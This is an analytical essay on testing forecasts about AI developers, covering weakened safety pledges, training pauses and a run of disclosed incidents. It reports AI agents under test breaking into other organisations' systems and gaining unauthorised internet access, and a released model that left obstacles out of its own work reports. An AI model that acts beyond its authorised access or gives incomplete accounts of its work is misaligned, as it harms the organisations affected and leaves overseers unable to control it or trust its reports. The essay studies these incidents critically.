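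The design also favours a positive result. A case could count as an example of a type only if scholars or policymakers had already drawn the analogy behind that type, so the historical cases are ones that people already thought resembled AI. The authors cite Hatz for the nuclear analogies. They present most of these results as background to the new benchmark, not as its findings.

Even a perfect score would not show which incentives were at work, because two cases can share the label "enforcement gap" although a company lobbied for a weak law in one and legislators ran out of time in the other. The main benchmark includes a more relevant task, in which language models predict the public actions an organisation will take in response to a bill. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model scored 0.13 without any history and 0.25 when it was given the organisation's actions on earlier bills. Another improved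 only from 0.15 to 0.18. An organisation's own record helped, but most of its behaviour remained hard to predict. Le and colleagues did not test whether another industry's record would have helped as much.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting one

Someone who has read about the tobacco companies knows to look for a gap between a developer's internal tests and its public statements. The tobacco case only has to suggest a hypothesis here, so the two industries don't have to be alike. If the hypothesis is wrong, the analyst loses some time checking it.

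The tobacco case is harder to use as evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has hidden a serious test result. The tobacco documents would be the same whether or not it had, so they can raise that estimate only by supporting a general claim about how often companies in such a position conceal what they know. A single notorious industry provides little evidence of how often that happens.

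The search that the tobacco case suggested can produce evidence about the developer itself. The analyst might check whether the developer's published results leave out tests it is known to have run. Suppose the probability of finding such an omission is 60 per cent if the developer is hiding something and 10 per cent if it isn't. If the analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the developer is hiding something, finding an omission would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, and finding none would lower it to 10 per cent.

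Past industries could also support a forecast if researchers chose them differently. They would need to list industries whose companies tested their own products for danger, and to do so before anyone looked at which companies had hidden the results. They could then count the companies that hid results and check whether the conditions that made hiding them profitable are present at the developer. Tobacco would be on the list, but because it suggested the hypothesis, researchers would have to test the hypothesis on the other industries.

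## Whether claims from a few developers held for those examined later

Researchers can also test a hypothesis on AI developers themselves, by checking whether it holds at companies that nobody had examined when it was proposed. Since early 2026, such evidence has emerged on three claims: that competition leads developers to weaken pledges that are hard to keep, that unauthorised actions by AI agents under test were not confined to one company, and that no leading developer will accept the disadvantages of stopping.

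Whether a later case can test a claim depends on when the evidence became public, not on when the event took place. Lipton argued that a successful prediction usually deserves more credit than a theory's fit with facts its author already knew, because the author could have adjusted the theory to fit them. A break-in that happened in May but came to light in September can test a claim from July. But if a company published a policy in 2025, someone making a claim in 2026 could have read it first, so the policy can't test that claim.

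### Competition loosens costly pledges

About a week after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, Tegmark concluded that all AI labs give in to competitive incentives. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) seemed to confirm this. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, and the Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had made a general promise to pause when they signed the Seoul commitments, but neither they nor Alibaba and DeepSeek had published conditions for halting development.

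Tegmark, who made the claim, chairs the Institute that reported the confirming evidence. He didn't assign the grades, but Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. In the Index's discussion of frameworks, a single reviewer made the remarks about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The dates and wording of the frameworks are therefore a better guide than the count of four.

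OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other companies' and doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm. It still includes a halt to development among the measures for "Critical" models, the most dangerous category. Anyone generalising from Anthropic in 2026 could already have known that OpenAI had loosened its promise.

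OpenAI's change does support an older claim. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They wrote this before any of the four changes, and before Meta had published a framework. They were right about the promises to pause, but all four companies have kept their frameworks and made them fuller. Their forecast also had no deadline and didn't define "inconvenient", so later events could confirm it but not refute it.

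Google DeepMind and Meta provide a better test of Tegmark's claim. The Index dates Meta's latest framework to 7 April 2026 and Google DeepMind's to 17 April, six and seven weeks after Anthropic's revision. But these dates don't show when each promise changed, and the reviewer compared Google DeepMind's text only with unspecified "earlier versions". According to METR's survey, both companies still had conditions for halting development in December 2025, so the retreat probably came in the next few months, unless METR and the reviewer used different standards. But Google DeepMind had already begun to weigh its models' risks against those of competitors' models by December, so part of its change was public before Tegmark spoke.

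The Index also describes who can approve an exception, the stage that Steel's method would compare. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on comparing the company's risks with its competitors'. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can overrule their internal safety advisers. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases, and Google DeepMind's framework names no single decision-maker. If four companies with such different procedures all moved in the same direction, the procedure probably doesn't determine the outcome, at least among companies with close rivals.

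Imitation and legal caution could also explain the changes. Google DeepMind and Meta may have imitated Anthropic, and a gap of six or seven weeks fits imitation at least as well as it fits competition, which had been intense for years. Legal caution may have contributed too. Gallagher reports that just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to satisfy the law and left its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. The law can't explain OpenAI's change, which came more than eight months before the law took effect, but it may have influenced the changes in 2026. Suppose the probability that both Google DeepMind and Meta would weaken their promises by June was 0.6 if competition was the main cause, and 0.5 if imitation and the law were. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2.

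The companies weakened their promises to pause but expanded their safety frameworks, so this was not a general retreat from safety policy. Promises that demanded little survived better than those that could delay a product, as we would expect if companies tend to abandon pledges that hurt them commercially. Legal caution explains this pattern almost as well, since the new laws require companies to publish frameworks but not to promise a pause.

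Looking only at revised texts also misses promises that a company leaves in place but doesn't keep. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent for lying, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model without some safeguards that critics believed its framework required, and called the wording ambiguous. Both cases came before Anthropic's revision, so they can't confirm a prediction based on it.

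### Unauthorised actions by agents under test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An outsider could have attributed the break-in to something specific to OpenAI, or predicted that other developers' agents had done similar things. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed.

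| Date | Developer | Organisations affected | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three | Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | One | Unclear |
| 18 September | Google | Three | An inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

Someone who predicted on 21 July that the problem extended beyond OpenAI would have been right about three more companies within nine weeks. Google's incident took place in May, before OpenAI's announcement, but it still tests the prediction because the public didn't know about it in July.

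These disclosures don't show that every developer's agents have acted in this way, but a developer's silence is weak evidence that its agents haven't. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a fifth developer had such an incident, and a 50 per cent chance that it would keep quiet if it did. Its silence would lower the probability only to 67 per cent. Unlike Anthropic, the developer may not have reviewed its records, and so may not know whether it had an incident. Early disclosures can also understate the problem. By late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though not all of that activity was necessarily a break-in.

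The incidents have at least three possible explanations, which extend to different developers:

- Shared incentives: developers in a hurry save money and time by isolating their tests poorly. Other companies with close rivals should then have the same problem.
- A shared evaluator: one outside company made a mistake while testing several developers' models. The problem should then affect only its clients.
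- Similar technology: the agents have become good enough to get past barriers that once contained them. Any developer with equally capable agents should then have the problem, even a state laboratory with no competitors.

A shared evaluator explains part of the pattern. Meta attributed its incident to an error in a test run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI has said that Irregular, one of its own testing partners, also ran tests in which an error gave models internet access. If the same mistake was behind both, Meta's incident is weaker evidence of a wider problem than a separate failure would be. But a shared evaluator can't explain the September incident, in which one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through an error in OpenAI's own systems.

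Incentives are harder to separate from technology. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the controls OpenAI announced in August add an average of 20 per cent to the computing power that parts of training need. OpenAI had therefore been saving money by doing without them, but that doesn't show that anyone had proposed them earlier and been turned down because of the cost. Its engineers may not have realised what their agents could do. After the September incident, OpenAI set teams of agents to test its strengthened defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. By then OpenAI had strong reasons to get its defences right, so the agents' abilities seem to be a large part of the problem.

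The companies' reasons for disclosing differed more than the incidents did. OpenAI could hardly have kept its intrusion quiet once Hugging Face had detected it. Anthropic searched its own records, but it published the results nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when people were likely to ask every developer about similar incidents. Google disclosed its incident about four months after it happened, and only after a newspaper had asked. These cases give reason to suspect that an unobserved developer's agents have overstepped, but not to expect the developer to admit it. Outsiders may also be unable to trace an undisclosed incident to a developer. In September the research lab Transluce reported that attempts to break into a Canadian government website resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

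### No leading developer will bear the cost of stopping

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a possible pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that all three made it conditional on other companies stopping too, and that no company had committed to stop first.

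In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said that tightening security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The lost research time may have cost much more, but outsiders can't easily estimate the amount.

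OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that GPT-6 Astra, the new model that had helped to prompt the August pause, met the Critical threshold for hacking ability, and announced stronger safeguards for its release. That month OpenAI also promised to slow or stop work on any system that it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, which is some evidence against the view that competition only ever weakens pledges, although OpenAI would itself judge which safeguards were sufficient.

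After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company also confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because of safety concerns.

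#### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off its models' internet access. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the shelved model kept to what it was authorised to do and with how it told users about its work.

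The replacement had a related fault. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that when describing its work, GPT-6.2 Astra more often left out obstacles it had met. In early tests it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and released it while still investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 may still have been safer than the model OpenAI shelved, but the shelving is better evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks than that it will wait until a fault is fixed.

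On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large-scale stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

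Amodei did not present this as a first step towards halting AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as still considering a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

#### Whether the pauses refute the claim

The claim is false if "stopping" includes any delay that a developer accepts to its own disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted such delays. It still holds for both companies if "stopping" means giving up frontier development for as long as the danger lasts, while rivals continue, since neither has done so. An intermediate version is that no leading developer will knowingly let a close rival overtake it. Anthropic's delay comes closer to testing this version,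 because OpenAI released a stronger model during the delay, but the effect on Anthropic's position won't be visible until its next model is ready.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped to repair systems that had let its agents attack other businesses, since another attack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had no incident of its own to respond to in November. But it was also setting up new computing systems to protect its models from theft, and training might have started late anyway if those weren't ready. A training schedule from before the decision would show how much of the six-week delay was a sacrifice.

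Anthropic was also in a better financial position to delay than most developers. It had raised $81 billion in a stock market debut on 19 November, so its example shows little about what a start-up would do just before a funding round. The example is still a reason not to infer too much from a weakened pledge, because an analyst who concluded from Anthropic's revised policy that it would refuse to delay while its rivals were close would have been wrong within ten months.

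### When narrowing a claim becomes an excuse

Some people who believed that no leading developer would stop can fairly reply that they never meant to rule out a pause of a few weeks. Karnofsky wrote "significantly" before any of the pauses, and he was talking about pauses that a policy causes. OpenAI's policy did play some part in August, because the company also had early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. But Karnofsky set no minimum length, so whether two weeks was significant is debatable. Tegmark's statement about all of the labs had no such qualification, and he would have to add one now to make the same reply.

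Adding a qualification afterwards is sometimes justified. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that a revised theory is an improvement if it predicts something new and some of its new predictions succeed. For example, someone might revise the claim to say that leading developers accept a delay only while they expect to stay roughly level with their rivals. This implies that Anthropic will start training if a rival pulls clearly ahead before Anthropic has met its higher standard, so the revised claim would fail if Anthropic extended the delay instead.

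Narrowing a claim is an excuse if it only removes the cases that contradicted the claim. If a critic says that developers never "really" stop, and then finds a reason why each pause wasn't real, no pause could refute the claim. Defenders of the developers can do the same by calling every delay proof of responsibility, even one that a company needed for repairs.

### The results and a fairer test

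| Claim | Known beforehand | Examined later | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition loosens costly pledges | Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, Meta | Probably held for both | Imitation or legal caution |
| Unauthorised actions were not confined to one company | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic, Meta, Google | Held for all three | A shared evaluator in some cases, similar technology in most |
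| No leading developer will bear the cost of stopping | Anthropic's weaker pledge and the companies' conditional support for a pause | OpenAI and Anthropic, when delay became costly | Failed for delays of weeks, untested for an open-ended stop | The pauses also served the companies' interests |

All three checks have the weakness that someone chose the exact wording of the claim after seeing at least some of the results. A fairer test would fix the wording in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial before treating any patients. For pledges, four companies would be suitable. G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA all had conditions for halting development in December 2025, by METR's count, and the Index didn't cover them. A researcher would first confirm that the conditions are still there and then publish a dated document with these parts:

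- **Prediction:** within 12 months, each company with a close rival will remove its condition for halting development or make it depend on competitors. Companies without a close rival will keep theirs.
- **Scope:** the four named companies. A close rival is one that sells a comparable model to the same customers, and the researcher classifies each company before the test begins.
- **Failure condition:** the claim fails if a company with a close rival keeps its condition even though this delays a release by a month or more, or if companies without close rivals weaken theirs just as often.
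- **Rival explanations:** if imitation is the cause, the new texts should borrow wording from earlier ones, whether or not the company has a close rival. If legal caution is the cause, the changes should come mainly at companies that the new laws cover.

Predicting a difference between companies is much riskier than predicting that all four will weaken their pledges. Suppose each company independently has an 80 per cent chance of weakening its pledge within the year for reasons unrelated to competition. A forecast that all four will do so would be right 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), even though the theory behind it was wrong. If two of the companies have close rivals and two don't, a forecast that only the two with close rivals will weaken their pledges would be right less than 3 per cent of the time (0.8² × 0.2²).

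People who don't know the prediction should compare the old and new texts, so that they don't look for the expected change. The researcher also has to decide in advance how to treat a company when no information about it turns up. Missing information is a minor problem for pledges, because the texts are public, but it could affect most of the results for incidents during testing. In those cases, the researcher should record a developer that has disclosed nothing as untested, not as a success or a failure.
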